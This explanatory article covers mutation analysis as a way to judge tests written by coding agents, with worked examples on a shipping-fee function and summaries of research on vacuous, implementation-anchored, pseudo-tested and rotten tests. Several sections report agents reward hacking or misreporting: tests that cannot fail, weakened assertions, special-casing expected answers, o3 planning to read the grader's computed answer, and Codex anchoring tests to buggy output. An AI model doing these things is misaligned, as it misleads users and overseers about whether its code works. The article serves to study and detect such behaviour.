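# Mutation analysis as a check on tests written by coding agents

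## Tests, planted bugs and why agents' own tests are in doubt

Mutation analysis is a way of checking software tests by planting bugs. A tool makes many copies of a working program, puts one small error into each copy, and runs the tests on all of them. The tests should fail on most of the copies, and if they don't, they could probably miss a real mistake too. Researchers have studied the method since the 1970s, mostly as a check on tests that people wrote. It has a newer use now that coding agents (language models that read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps) write many tests, often for code they wrote minutes earlier.

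The question here is what the number of planted bugs caught by an agent's tests shows about those tests, and whether a low number is evidence that the agent was gaming the measure used to grade or train it. Another question is whether the count is worth the computation, since every planted bug requires another run of the tests.

### What a test checks

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of another program and checks the result. Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of 50 or more:

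```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A test for this function takes three lines:

```python
def test_large_order_ships_free():
    fee = shipping_fee(80)
    assert fee == 0
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that must hold or the test fails. Assertions are the usual form of an oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. An oracle needs knowledge from outside the code. Here the expected 0 comes from the shop's rule, and the test would be much less useful if its author had run the function and copied its output.

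Test files also contain a lot of code that does not check whether a result is correct. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The five models that wrote enough test files to compare used more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the issues it solved. A print statement only displays a value, so whoever reads the output has to judge whether it is correct. Assertions vary in strictness. `assert fee is not None` passes for any value other than `None`, while `assert fee == 0` passes only if the fee is zero. Between 51% and 60% of each model's assertions checked for an exact value.

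Programmers call a set of tests, or suite, green when every test passes, meaning that no assertion failed on the inputs the tests tried. The suite above is green if `shipping_fee(80)` returns 0, but a function that returned 0 for every order would also pass. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) notes that unit tests confirm behaviour but do not prove that incorrect code would fail. Mark Seemann, on the ploeh blog in January 2026, traces this gap to not having seen the tests fail. A programmer who writes a test before the feature exists sees it fail first, and so has some evidence that it can fail, whereas tests for existing code usually pass from the start. When a language model has written tests for existing code, Seemann thinks that having them all pass is "hardly a useful criterion".

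### Why the author matters

An agent's task often ends when its test suite passes. OpenAI trained the model behind its Codex agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the model can "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result", and Codex shows users its test outputs as evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude Code agent, recommends giving the agent a check it can run, so that it keeps working and rerunning the check until it passes. Users can also install a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row.

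This advice is sensible when somebody else wrote the tests. An agent that writes its own tests can make them pass by getting the code right or by writing tests that the code already passes. Writing easy tests often takes less work, and the output looks the same, so there is an incentive to write them even without any ill will in the model.

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial agents to write test suites for 240 open-source projects. The prompt for the C++ projects told the agents to write only assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed, and to stop when the tests were finished and the whole suite passed. It included a command for running the suite but no way to check whether an assertion could fail. It also forbade edits to the source code, which ruled out the simplest check, breaking the code in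 place to see whether the tests failed.

How much this matters in practice depends on the model, because some models write tests far more often than others. Chen and colleagues found that when the prompt let the model choose whether to write tests, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes) made to everyday repositories in 2025. They found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

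Anthropic recommends having a fresh model try to refute the result, and OpenAI calls manual review essential. But Seemann points out on the ploeh blog that even a proper review of a test can miss an assertion that is true by construction.

### Reward hacking and honest slips

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for grading or training without doing the intended task. The measure is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the example of passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the reward specifies the goal only in part, so training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether or not it solves the problem. Known tricks in coding tasks include deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success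 status.

An honest mistake can produce the same test file as a hack, so the finished test doesn't show which occurred. For example, an agent might write an assertion that compares a value with itself because it mistyped a variable name while trying to check the code, or because it failed several times to get a proper assertion to pass and then wrote one that could not fail. Only the second is a hack, because the agent would not have done it without a score at stake.

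In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes a task that allowed only a small set of operations from a machine-learning library. Models often used forbidden operations and often scored very highly. METR could not tell whether they had learned a strategy for raising their reward or had just forgotten the instruction, and it left the task out of its count. Other cases were much clearer. On one task, OpenAI's o3 planned to fetch the answer that the grading code had already computed. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

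Researchers who have to label thousands of runs need a definition of reward hacking that does not depend on the agent's motive. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by what the agent does, so code that special-cases the expected answers counts, but reading the test files does not. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes weakened assertions in its list of behaviours open to hacking, under "test-oracle tampering". *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, has a category for tests that the agent wrote and presented as validation but that cannot fail. It treats such a test as a fault in honest reporting, which is not enough by itself for a verdict of reward hacking. That seems the right default, because a useless new test may just be poor work, whereas an agent that weakens an existing assertion had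 the better version in front of it.

### Vacuous tests and implementation-anchored tests

A vacuous test passes whatever the code under test does. Here are four ways to write one for the delivery fee:

```python
def test_self_comparison():
    fee = shipping_fee(80)
    assert fee == fee

def test_true_of_every_value():
    assert len(str(shipping_fee(80))) >= 0

def test_swallowed_exception():
    try:
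        assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
    except Exception:
        pass

def test_mock_of_itself():
    shipping_fee = Mock(return_value=0)
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
```

The self-comparison holds for any fee, and so does the length check, because no text has negative length. In the swallowed exception, the assertion is a good one, but a failed assertion in Python raises an exception and the last two lines discard it. The final test never runs the real function. It replaces it with a mock, a stand-in object with scripted answers, and then confirms the script. (Strictly, the self-comparison and the length check would still fail if `shipping_fee` crashed. They accept every fee, which is not quite every behaviour.)

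Mocks are useful for replacing a database or web service that would make a test slow or unpredictable. But, as Hora and Robbes note, a test built on mocks guarantees success only if the mocks match what they replace. They found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of test commits by others. They counted the mocks but did not assess whether they were appropriate, so most of them may be reasonable.

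Some tests are nearly vacuous. The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail. The model chose a scenario in which the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was 0, and all three of the test's assertions still held when the benchmark replaced the whole function body with `return 0`. The test is not strictly vacuous, because it would fail if the function returned 3, but it cannot distinguish a working function from one that does nothing.

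Replacing a function body with a do-nothing version in this way is called stubbing. Pasternak and colleagues use it to define their "vacuous-test rate", the share of tests that pass on both the original and the stubbed code. Their definition is broader than the one above and includes tests like GPT-5.4's.

An implementation-anchored test can fail, but its expected values come from the code's present behaviour. Suppose the programmer had written `total > 50` by mistake, so that an order of exactly 50 pays for delivery. An agent runs the function, sees 5, and writes:

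```python
def test_order_of_fifty():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 5
```

The assertion is exact and runs the real function, but it passes with the bug present. It has some value for detecting later changes, but none as evidence that the code is right, because the expected value came from the code itself.

In the reasoning traces of OpenAI's Codex, Pasternak and colleagues found real cases of the agent writing tests to match faulty code. In a geometry library, the agent wrote that the area of a circle came out as 2πr² instead of πr², but its final test still required 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the right answer is 4π. In a library for river data, the agent's first test expected the specific error that the source code was meant to raise when inputs were missing. The program raised a different error further on, and the agent rewrote the test to require that one. The agent had been told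 to deliver a passing suite and leave the source alone, which partly explains both choices, but both tests are still wrong.

### Mutation analysis step by step

The procedure starts by running the suite on the original program. Every test must pass, because a test that already fails would also fail on nearly every altered copy and so appear to catch the bugs planted there.

Next, a tool generates mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate change each. The changes come from mutation operators, which Mull's *Introduction to Mutation Testing* defines as predefined rules that change or remove a statement or expression. Common ones are:

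- relational operator replacement, such as `>=` to `>`
- arithmetic operator replacement, such as `+` to `-`
- condition negation, which makes an `if` take the opposite branch
- constant replacement, such as a number c to c + 1 or to 0
- statement deletion, such as dropping a method call

In *Killed any mutants lately?*, the programmer kqr (2026) adds skipped checks for missing values, altered text-matching patterns and early error returns to the list, and suggests reversing old bug fixes to get realistic mutants. kqr also has language models write mutants, telling them not to read the tests first. All of these are small errors, and mutation analysis relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch nearly all complex ones.

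The tool then runs the tests on each mutant and records the results. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails, hangs or crashes on the mutant. A mutant survives if tests run the changed code and all of them pass. If no test runs the changed code, the mutant is "not covered". A timeout usually means that the change created an endless loop. Stryker, a widely used mutation tool, counts a timeout as a detection because the same bug would stop a project's automated checks from finishing (*Mutant states and metrics*).

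Here are five mutants of `shipping_fee`, with the three-line test from the beginning as the whole suite:

| Change | Operator | Result for an order of 80 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` to `> 50` | relational | 0 | survived |
| `>= 50` to `< 50` | relational | 5 | killed |
| `>= 50` to `>= 51` | constant | 0 | survived |
| `return 0` to `return 1` | constant | 1 | killed |
| `return 5` to `return 6` | constant | 0 | not covered |

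Both mutants survived because no test tries an order of exactly 50. Other mutants survive because they don't change the program's behaviour. These are called equivalent mutants, and no valid test can kill them.

### The score and what it divides by

The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test kills:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants counted

The suite above kills two of five mutants, a score of 40%. Tools mostly count kills the same way, but they differ in which mutants they include in the denominator. Suppose the function were in Rust, which checks types before running anything, and the tool had also made a sixth mutant that compares the total with a piece of text. The compiler would reject that mutant. The score would then be 2/6 (33%) of all mutants, 2/5 (40%) of compiled mutants, or 2/4 (50%) of covered mutants, which are those in code that some test runs.

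Pasternak and colleagues calculate their main score over the compiled mutants in a sample of at most 120 per project, and report the score over covered mutants separately. Stryker also offers both scores, but it excludes mutants that break the test runner, for instance by exhausting its memory. The covered score measures only how well the tests check the code they reach, so a suite that tests one function thoroughly and ignores the rest of the program can score 100%. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same denominator and the same set of mutation operators.

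A score for the whole suite can also hide useless tests among good ones. The per-test kill count, the number of mutants that one test kills by itself, is a finer measure. Stryker similarly sorts tests into those that kill at least one mutant, those that run mutated code but kill no mutants, and those that never run mutated code.

### Why line coverage is not enough

Line coverage, the more familiar measure of a test suite, is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It doesn't measure whether the tests check the results. The three-line test runs two of the three lines inside `shipping_fee`, so its coverage is 67%. Deleting its assertion leaves coverage at 67% but lowers the mutation score from 40% to zero. Stryker makes the same point about tests that have no assertions and are written only to raise coverage.

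Even a suite with full coverage can miss planted bugs. With a second test, which checks that an order of 20 pays 5, the suite runs every line and both branches of the `if` but kills only three of the five mutants. Killing the other two takes a third test, for an order of exactly 50, which adds no coverage. kqr gives a longer example, using a short script for splitting expenses among friends. Four plausible tests reach 100% branch coverage, but the imagined user's copy of the script still gets the sums badly wrong. kqr also reports never having seen a mutation score above roughly 40% on a real codebase.

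Measuring coverage takes much less computation than mutation analysis, since it needs one run of the test suite rather than one per mutant. In a February 2026 post on the ploeh blog, Seemann would keep high coverage as a minimum requirement for tests that language models write, and he treats low coverage as a bad sign.

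## What follows from the definitions: which worthless tests a mutation score exposes

Part of what a mutation score shows follows from the definitions alone, and one small program is enough to work it out. The shop still ships orders of 50 or more free and charges 5 for the rest, and the agent's function, here shortened to `fee`, has the strict comparison that wrongly charges an order of exactly 50:

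```python
def fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A mutation tool makes six mutants of this code. The table shows which of four tests kill each one.

| Mutant | `fee(60) == fee(60)` | `fee(50) == 5` | `fee(51) == 0` | `fee(10) == 5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` | survives | killed | survives | survives |
| `total < 50` | survives | survives | killed | killed |
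| `total > 51` | survives | survives | killed | survives |
| `return 0` to `return 1` | survives | survives | killed | survives |
| `return 5` to `return 6` | survives | killed | survives | killed |
| whole body returns `None` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| **Per-test kill count** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The `total >= 50` mutant is the correct program, because it charges what the shop's rule requires. The tool cannot detect this because it compares mutants only with the agent's code and counts every difference from that code as a planted bug.

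### Vacuous tests kill nothing

A vacuous test passes whatever the code does, so it passes on every mutant of any program and kills none. A test that has killed even one mutant is therefore not vacuous.

The self-comparison `fee(60) == fee(60)` shows how this happens. The fee for an order of 60 becomes 5 on one mutant, 1 on another and `None` on a third, but both sides of the comparison change together.

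Crashes are an exception. If the last mutant in the table raised an error instead of returning `None`, `fee(60) == fee(60)` would kill it and have a count of one, although the test checks no more than before. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) reports an extreme case in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. A mutation tool made 69 mutants of one method (a function that belongs to a class), and the tests killed all 69 because every mutant crashed. The tests still passed when the researchers deleted the method's whole body. Across 21 Java projects, they found 63 methods that had a perfect mutation score even though the tests passed with the method's body deleted, but 34 of these had only one or two mutants. Counting kills by a failed assertion separately from kills by a crash would be safer.

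### Innocent reasons for a zero

The inference does not work in reverse, since a sound test can also have a kill count of zero. This can happen for several reasons:

- **There is no mutant in the code it reaches.** Tools often plant bugs in only a sample of places. Pasternak and colleagues spread their samples of at most 120 mutants over projects of up to 10,000 lines of code. A good test of a function that the sample missed has nothing to kill.
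- **It checks a narrow property.** A test that calls `fee(10**9)` and asserts nothing kills none of the six mutants, but it would fail if very large orders crashed the program. Even `fee(60) == fee(60)` has a possible defence. It calls the function twice, so it would fail if the fee depended on a hidden counter, and for a function that stores earlier answers this might be worth checking.
- **It reaches only equivalent mutants.** If order totals are always whole numbers, changing `total > 50` to `total >= 51` has no effect.

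If a test kills no mutants, that is therefore a reason to read it, and reading only those tests is much less work than reading the whole suite. Running more mutants can show that a test is not vacuous, if it kills one of them, but no finite number of surviving mutants can prove that it is vacuous. The proof has to come from the test itself, for example from seeing that both sides of the comparison are the same call.

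### Why strong tests hide vacuous ones

If K(t) is the set of mutants that test t kills, the score of a whole suite depends on the union of these sets:

mutation score = size of the union of all K(t) ÷ mutants counted

A vacuous test adds an empty set to the union, which leaves it unchanged. The three tests on the right of the table together kill all six mutants, so as a suite they score 100%. Adding 97 copies of `fee(60) == fee(60)` would leave the score at 100%, even though 97 of the 100 tests would be worthless.

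Removing one test at a time and checking whether the score drops doesn't distinguish a redundant test from a vacuous one. Without `fee(10) == 5`, the suite still scores 100%, because the other two tests kill the same three mutants. Counting kills per test does distinguish them, since the redundant test kills three mutants and a vacuous test kills none. But this takes more computation, because the tool has to run every test that reaches a mutant. To compute the suite's score, it can stop at the first test that kills the mutant.

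### The suite that asserts the bug scores higher

One of the three tests that together score 100% is wrong: `fee(50) == 5`, the implementation-anchored test from earlier. It kills three mutants, as many as the sound test `fee(10) == 5`, but one of the mutants it kills is the correct program.

An agent that worked from the shop's rule would have written `fee(50) == 0` instead. That test correctly fails on the agent's code, but mutation analysis requires a suite that passes on the original code, so somebody has to fix the code or drop the test. If the agent drops it, `fee(51) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5` remain. These two tests kill five of the six mutants, and the surviving mutant is the correct program.

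So the suite that asserts the bug scores 100%, and the suite with no wrong tests scores 83%. Adding more correct tests could not close this gap, because one of the mutants is the correct program, and a test can kill it only by wrongly failing on it. Whenever a mutant happens to fix the bug, only a wrong test can bring the score up to 100%.

Some automated pipelines routinely drop the failing test. The system in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) runs every generated test twice on the unmutated code and removes any test that fails there, logging it as a "wrong-oracle test". This rule prevents false kills, but it relies on the unmutated code being correct. It would delete `fee(50) == 0` from the tests for `fee` and keep `fee(50) == 5`.

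*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this problem the "Regression Only Trap". Generated tests that must pass on the current version of the code cannot catch bugs in that version, whether new or old. They can only protect present behaviour against later changes, which the paper calls hardening. `fee(50) == 5` hardens the code in this sense, but the first change it blocks may well be the one that fixes the bug.

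In this example the fix is one of the mutants, which is only likely when the bug is very small. Anchored tests also kill mutants when the bug is larger. For example, the test Codex wrote for the geometry library required the wrong circle area, 2πr². If the code writes the 2 in that formula as a constant, the constant replacement that Pasternak and colleagues used produces mutants that compute 3πr² and 0. Both are also wrong, and the test kills both. A test that requires the exact current output kills any mutant that changes that output, whether or not the output was correct.

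The list of surviving mutants can be more useful here than the score. A reviewer who sees that `total >= 50` survived, and knows the shop's rule, may realise that the mutant is right and the code is wrong. An agent given only the code and told to kill the survivors would probably run `fee(50)`, see 5, and write the anchored test.

### Stubbing and pseudo-tested methods

The last mutant in the table replaces the whole function body, a technique called stubbing or extreme mutation. It requires far fewer mutants than the usual method because a program has far fewer functions than instructions, but *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) notes that it is less precise at locating weaknesses in a test suite.

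Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, used stubbing to test whether coverage is a good guide to a suite's quality. Their opening example is a class with two methods, `isEven` and `add`, which adds a number to a total that starts at 0. The only test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. It covers every statement and branch, but it would also pass if `add` did nothing, because 0 is even too. They call a method like `add` pseudo-tested, meaning that tests run it but none fails when its logic is removed.

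They then stubbed the methods of 14 open-source Java projects one at a time and ran the tests that covered each method. In the six projects with unit tests, an average of 11% of the methods were pseudo-tested. The average was 35% in the eight projects where they used system tests, which run a large part of the program and check the end result. Individual projects ranged from 2% to 71%. The researchers also used method names to rate the importance of the pseudo-tested methods, and in 11 of the 14 projects more than half had medium or high importance.

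Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different tool on 21 Java projects. They left out trivial methods, such as those that only return a stored value, and analysed the remaining 28,808. Of these, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. They also planted ordinary mutants in the same code. In every project, the tests killed a smaller share of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods than in other methods. The difference was smallest in pdfbox, a library for PDF files, where the tests killed 32% of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods and 68% of those in other methods.

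Some of the tests behind these numbers closely resemble the vacuous tests above. Apache Commons IO, a mature project written by people, has a class that copies its output to two streams. Its test compared the two streams with each other, much as `fee(60) == fee(60)` compares a result with itself. Removing the code that writes the output left both streams empty, so they still matched. A test in Apache Commons Codec called a method on a list of name pairs but asserted nothing about the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the list had been wrong all along. The maintainers accepted repairs to both tests.

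But not every pseudo-tested method is a problem. The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 of them with the researchers and thought only 30 were worth more testing. The others included generated code, debugging messages, and short methods that pass work on to another method.

Both studies classify methods rather than individual tests, and a method stops being pseudo-tested as soon as one test fails on a stub. A method with one good test and ten vacuous ones therefore looks fine, so this classification hides vacuous tests just as the suite's score does. Finding them requires recording each test's result separately, as Pasternak and colleagues do for their vacuous-test rate.

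### False alarms from stubs

A stub can return the right answer by coincidence. If the stub for `fee` returns 0, the sound test `fee(51) == 0` still passes, although that test kills more of the six mutants than any other in the table. A tool that used only this stub would classify the test as vacuous. That would be wrong if the suite also contained `fee(10) == 5`, which fails on the stub. It would be partly justified if every test expected 0, as in the mail-processing example from *SWE Atlas*, because the suite would then accept a function that does nothing.

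Niedermayr and colleagues mostly avoided this by making two stubs for each method that returns a simple value, one returning 0 and the other 1, or one returning false and the other true. A test that requires one exact value cannot pass on both stubs, but `fee(60) == fee(60)` can. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* calls a method "partially-tested" if only one of its stubs survives, as would be the case for `fee` if `fee(51) == 0` were its only test.

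Pasternak and colleagues' Python stubs return `None`, which also works well for numbers because `None` does not equal 0. In C++ and Rust, some of their stubs raise an error instead, so a test with no assertions fails just by calling the function and is wrongly counted as non-vacuous.

A different kind of false alarm occurs when the stubbed code has no effect on the answer. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe a method in the logic solver SAT4J that 68 tests ran indirectly. The method made the solver faster without changing its answers, so those tests may have checked the answers well. The lead developer still wrote a new test in which the method made a visible difference.

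Stubs can also miss weak tests, because stubs are so easy to detect. *Descartes* (2018), which describes the stubbing tool that Vera-Pérez and colleagues used, includes a real method whose tests caught every stub but missed some finer mutants, because no test checked a particular corner case. In the shop example, `fee(10) == 5` fails on both the 0 stub and the 1 stub, so by this standard the function is tested, even though no test uses an order large enough to ship free. Stubbing doesn't expose anchored tests either, because `fee(50) == 5` fails on both stubs, just as a sound test would.

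### Running new tests on the old code

When an agent changes existing code, there is a cheaper way to find out whether its new tests can fail: run them on the version from before the change. This takes one extra run and no mutants. In the notation of Harman and colleagues, where R is the new revision and Parent(R) the one before it, a test t of new behaviour should satisfy:

Fails(t) on Parent(R), and Passes(t) on R

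A vacuous test passes on both. Suppose the shop used to charge every customer 5, and the agent's change introduced free delivery for large orders, with the mistake at exactly 50:

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(60) == fee(60)` | passes | passes |
| `fee(51) == 0` | fails | passes |
| `fee(10) == 5` | passes | passes |
| `fee(50) == 5` | passes | passes |
| `fee(50) == 0` | fails | fails |

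The check clears `fee(51) == 0` and flags the self-comparison. It also flags `fee(10) == 5`, a sound test of behaviour the change did not affect. After a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, it would flag every sound test, so it suits only tests meant to cover new behaviour.

The anchored test `fee(50) == 5` is also flagged, but only because the old code happened to return 5 too. If the shop had previously shipped everything free, this test would have failed before the change and passed after it, as a proper test does. The result for `fee(50) == 0` is more informative. This test fails on both versions, so either the test is wrong or the change is incomplete, and here the change is incomplete. A pipeline that keeps only passing tests discards this evidence.

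The check is weakest for new functions. If `fee` did not exist before the change, any test that called it would fail on the old code, including the self-comparison. Harman and colleagues define building separately from passing and failing, and a test has to build on a revision before it can run there. Python has no such build step, so a checker would need to distinguish a missing function from a failed assertion.

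### Assertions that never run

Some tests contain a reasonable assertion that the computer never reaches:

```python
def test_large_orders_ship_free():
    for total in [t for t in (10, 20, 50) if t > 50]:
        assert fee(total) == 0
```

None of the three sample orders is above 50, so the loop has nothing to go through and the test passes. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2018), in *Rotten Green Tests*, named such tests after the green mark that test software shows for a pass. Their main example, from the programming language Pharo, printed a list to a stream and then looped over the printed text to check each item, but it read the text from a variable that stayed empty. Somebody reported the problem in February 2013. The maintainers closed the report without changing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

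To find these tests, the researchers' tool, DrTest, scans each test's code for assertions, including those in helper functions, then runs the test once and records whether any assertion executed. A passing test that contains assertions but executes none is rotten. A test with no assertions is a smoke test, which DrTest puts in a separate category because its author may only have wanted to check that nothing crashes.

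In a larger study with the same title, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) ran DrTest on 19,905 tests from mature Pharo projects and found that 294 (about 1.5%) were rotten. *RTj* (2019) applies the idea to Java and reports 427 rotten tests. One of them, in the data-processing system Apache Flink, had all its assertions inside an `if` whose condition was never true. In *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (2021), Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues found that some rotten tests in Pharo and Python had been hiding real bugs.

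The method raises some false alarms. In one Pharo test, the assertion correctly did not run, because it stood at a point the program was never supposed to reach. A more serious limitation is that the method only detects assertions that don't run. The four kinds of vacuous test shown earlier (the self-comparison, the length check, the swallowed exception and the mock of itself) all execute their assertions, so DrTest would class them as good tests. A per-test kill count would catch these four and most rotten tests, but it would take much more computation and would not show which assertion had failed to run.

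### What a reference implementation adds

None of these checks can reliably expose `fee(50) == 5`, because they compare the test with the agent's code, or with altered and older versions of it, and the test matches the agent's code. Exposing it requires independent evidence of what the shop should charge, such as a reference implementation, which is a program that people accept as correct. On a correct version of `fee`, `fee(50) == 5` fails and `fee(50) == 0` passes, the reverse of their results on the agent's code.

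*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison, with 165 open-source applications that each have a written specification and a reference implementation. Agents write a test suite from the specification without seeing the code. The benchmark runs each test on the reference and reports the share that pass, called the validity rate. It then drops the failing tests and calculates a mutation score from the rest. The mutants are altered versions of the reference, not of anything the agent wrote.

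This reverses the order of the two suites in the shop example. The correct program, with `total >= 50`, has six corresponding mutants: `> 50`, `< 50`, `>= 51`, the two changed fees and the `None` stub. The anchored suite loses `fee(50) == 5` because that test fails on the correct program, and its two remaining tests kill four of the six mutants (67%). The survivors are `total > 50`, the agent's original bug, and `total >= 51`, which is the same bug if totals are whole numbers. The suite that includes `fee(50) == 0` kills all six.

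The kill count is still needed when there is a reference implementation. The test `fee(60) == fee(60)` passes on a correct program, so a suite of only such tests would have a validity rate of 100% and a mutation score of zero.

The reference may also have bugs. Egashira and colleagues aligned their specifications, reference tests and mutants with the reference implementations, and they acknowledge that all of these inherit the implementations' bugs and accidental behaviour. They removed the obvious cases by hand, including tests that expected a crash at a particular line of the source code, but think subtler ones may remain. New software usually has no reference to run. The agent has only a written specification, so it has to work out the correct fee for an order of 50 from the shop's rule.

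## Do tests that catch planted bugs also catch real ones?

A reference implementation can expose wrong expected values, but a mutation score still counts only planted bugs. Programmers care about planted bugs because they hope that tests that catch them will also catch real ones. That hope rests on two hypotheses from early work on mutation analysis.

### The two hypotheses

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) wrote in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated it formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, together with the competent programmer hypothesis, which is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to a correct one.

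Let P be the program, f the function it is meant to compute, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis is then that P computes f or some member of Φ does. The tester looks for a set of inputs D that meets two conditions:

1. P(x) = f(x) for every input x in D.
2. Every program Q in Φ either behaves like P on all inputs or gives a different result from P on some input in D.

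If both conditions hold, P is correct. Suppose P were incorrect. Then some Q in Φ would compute f, and since P does not, Q and P must differ on some input in D, by condition 2. P would be wrong on that input, which contradicts condition 1.

Φ usually contains far too many programs to run, so testers use only the ordinary mutants, which each differ from P by one small change. The coupling effect is the claim that inputs that meet condition 2 for these mutants also meet it for all or nearly all of the rest of Φ.

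Condition 1 is easy to overlook. Somebody has to know what f requires and check the program's results against it. A test that takes its expected value from P, like the one that expects a charge of 5 for an order of exactly 50, skips this check. Even if both hypotheses are true, a high score from such tests is no evidence that the code is right.

Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for a few very simple kinds of program. One was the decision table, a list of rules that match yes-or-no conditions to actions. If every rule has a different set of actions, inputs that kill all the single-entry mutants of a table also distinguish it from every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions. The proof fails without that restriction. As a counterexample, Budd and colleagues give two different tables that agree on eight inputs, even though those inputs kill every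 mutant of the first table. No such proof exists for ordinary programming languages, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### When one fault hides another

The coupling effect could fail through fault masking, where one fault cancels the effect of another. Suppose a library lends books free for three days and then charges 2 a day:

```python
def fine(days):
    late = days - 3
    return late * 2
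```

Two wrong constants can mask each other:

| Version | `fine(5)` | `fine(6)` |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 4 | 6 |
| `days - 1` | 8 | 10 |
| `late * 1` | 2 | 3 |
| both faults | 4 | 5 |

A test that expects 4 for a five-day loan catches either fault alone but misses them when both are present. A test of a six-day loan catches all three faulty versions.

Early experiments suggested that masking is rare. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce cite work by Lipton and Sayward and by Offutt in which tests that were sufficient for single mutants also killed up to 99% of double mutants and 99% of a sample of triple mutants. But these results concern only combinations of mutants. Offutt distinguished this "mutation coupling effect" from the general coupling effect, which covers simple and complex faults of any kind.

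Wah tried to explain the coupling effect mathematically by modeling a program as a chain of functions, each of which maps the same set of n values one-to-one onto itself. In this model, a single test misses about one faulty program in n, and two tests miss about one in n². Wah also concluded that coupling weakens as the number of functions in the chain approaches n. Gopinath and colleagues consider the model too simple for real software because real functions often take one type of value and return another. The model also treats every replacement function as equally likely, although a small slip in a sorting program is very unlikely to turn it into a random shuffle.

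Their own theory considers two functions, g followed by h, with one fault in each. A test has already detected the fault in g, so h receives a wrong value. The second fault masks the first only if the faulty h turns that wrong value into the original right answer. In the library example, the faulty second line receives 4 instead of 2 and happens to return 4. If h accepts m different values and can return n, there are n^m possible versions of h, and n^(m−1) of them return the required answer for the one input that matters. If all versions are equally likely:

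probability of masking = n^(m−1) ÷ n^m = 1 ÷ n

The formula predicts that masking is very unlikely for a function that returns whole numbers, because n is very large, but that it happens half the time for a function that returns only true or false, because n is 2.

The theory covers only faults that can be split between two functions. For example, the Python line `x, y = y, x` exchanges two values. Changing it to `x, y = x, y` takes two edits, but they can't be separated into two functions, so Gopinath and colleagues count them as a single new fault. They also keep Wah's assumption that all faulty versions are equally likely. They argue informally that masking would still be uncommon with more realistic faults, but they can't calculate its probability, so they use data instead.

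Researchers undid past code changes one at a time in the latest versions of 25 Apache Commons projects and kept the reversals that made at least one test fail. They then combined these at random into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that failed on a single reversal also failed on a pair that included it. In the mathematics library, where they combined up to 64 reversals at once, the figure was 99.0%. The exception was beanutils, which had only five usable reversals. Combining two of them cut the average number of failing tests from 4.8 to 1.6.

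This is good evidence that faults seldom hide one another. It is much weaker evidence about mutation scores, because the tests already caught every fault in the experiment. A high score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch single real faults, including those that look nothing like a mutant.

### Comparisons with real faults

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with 38 real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. Developers had found and corrected most of these faults during testing and use. The researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests and ran them on the faulty versions and on every tenth mutant. The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

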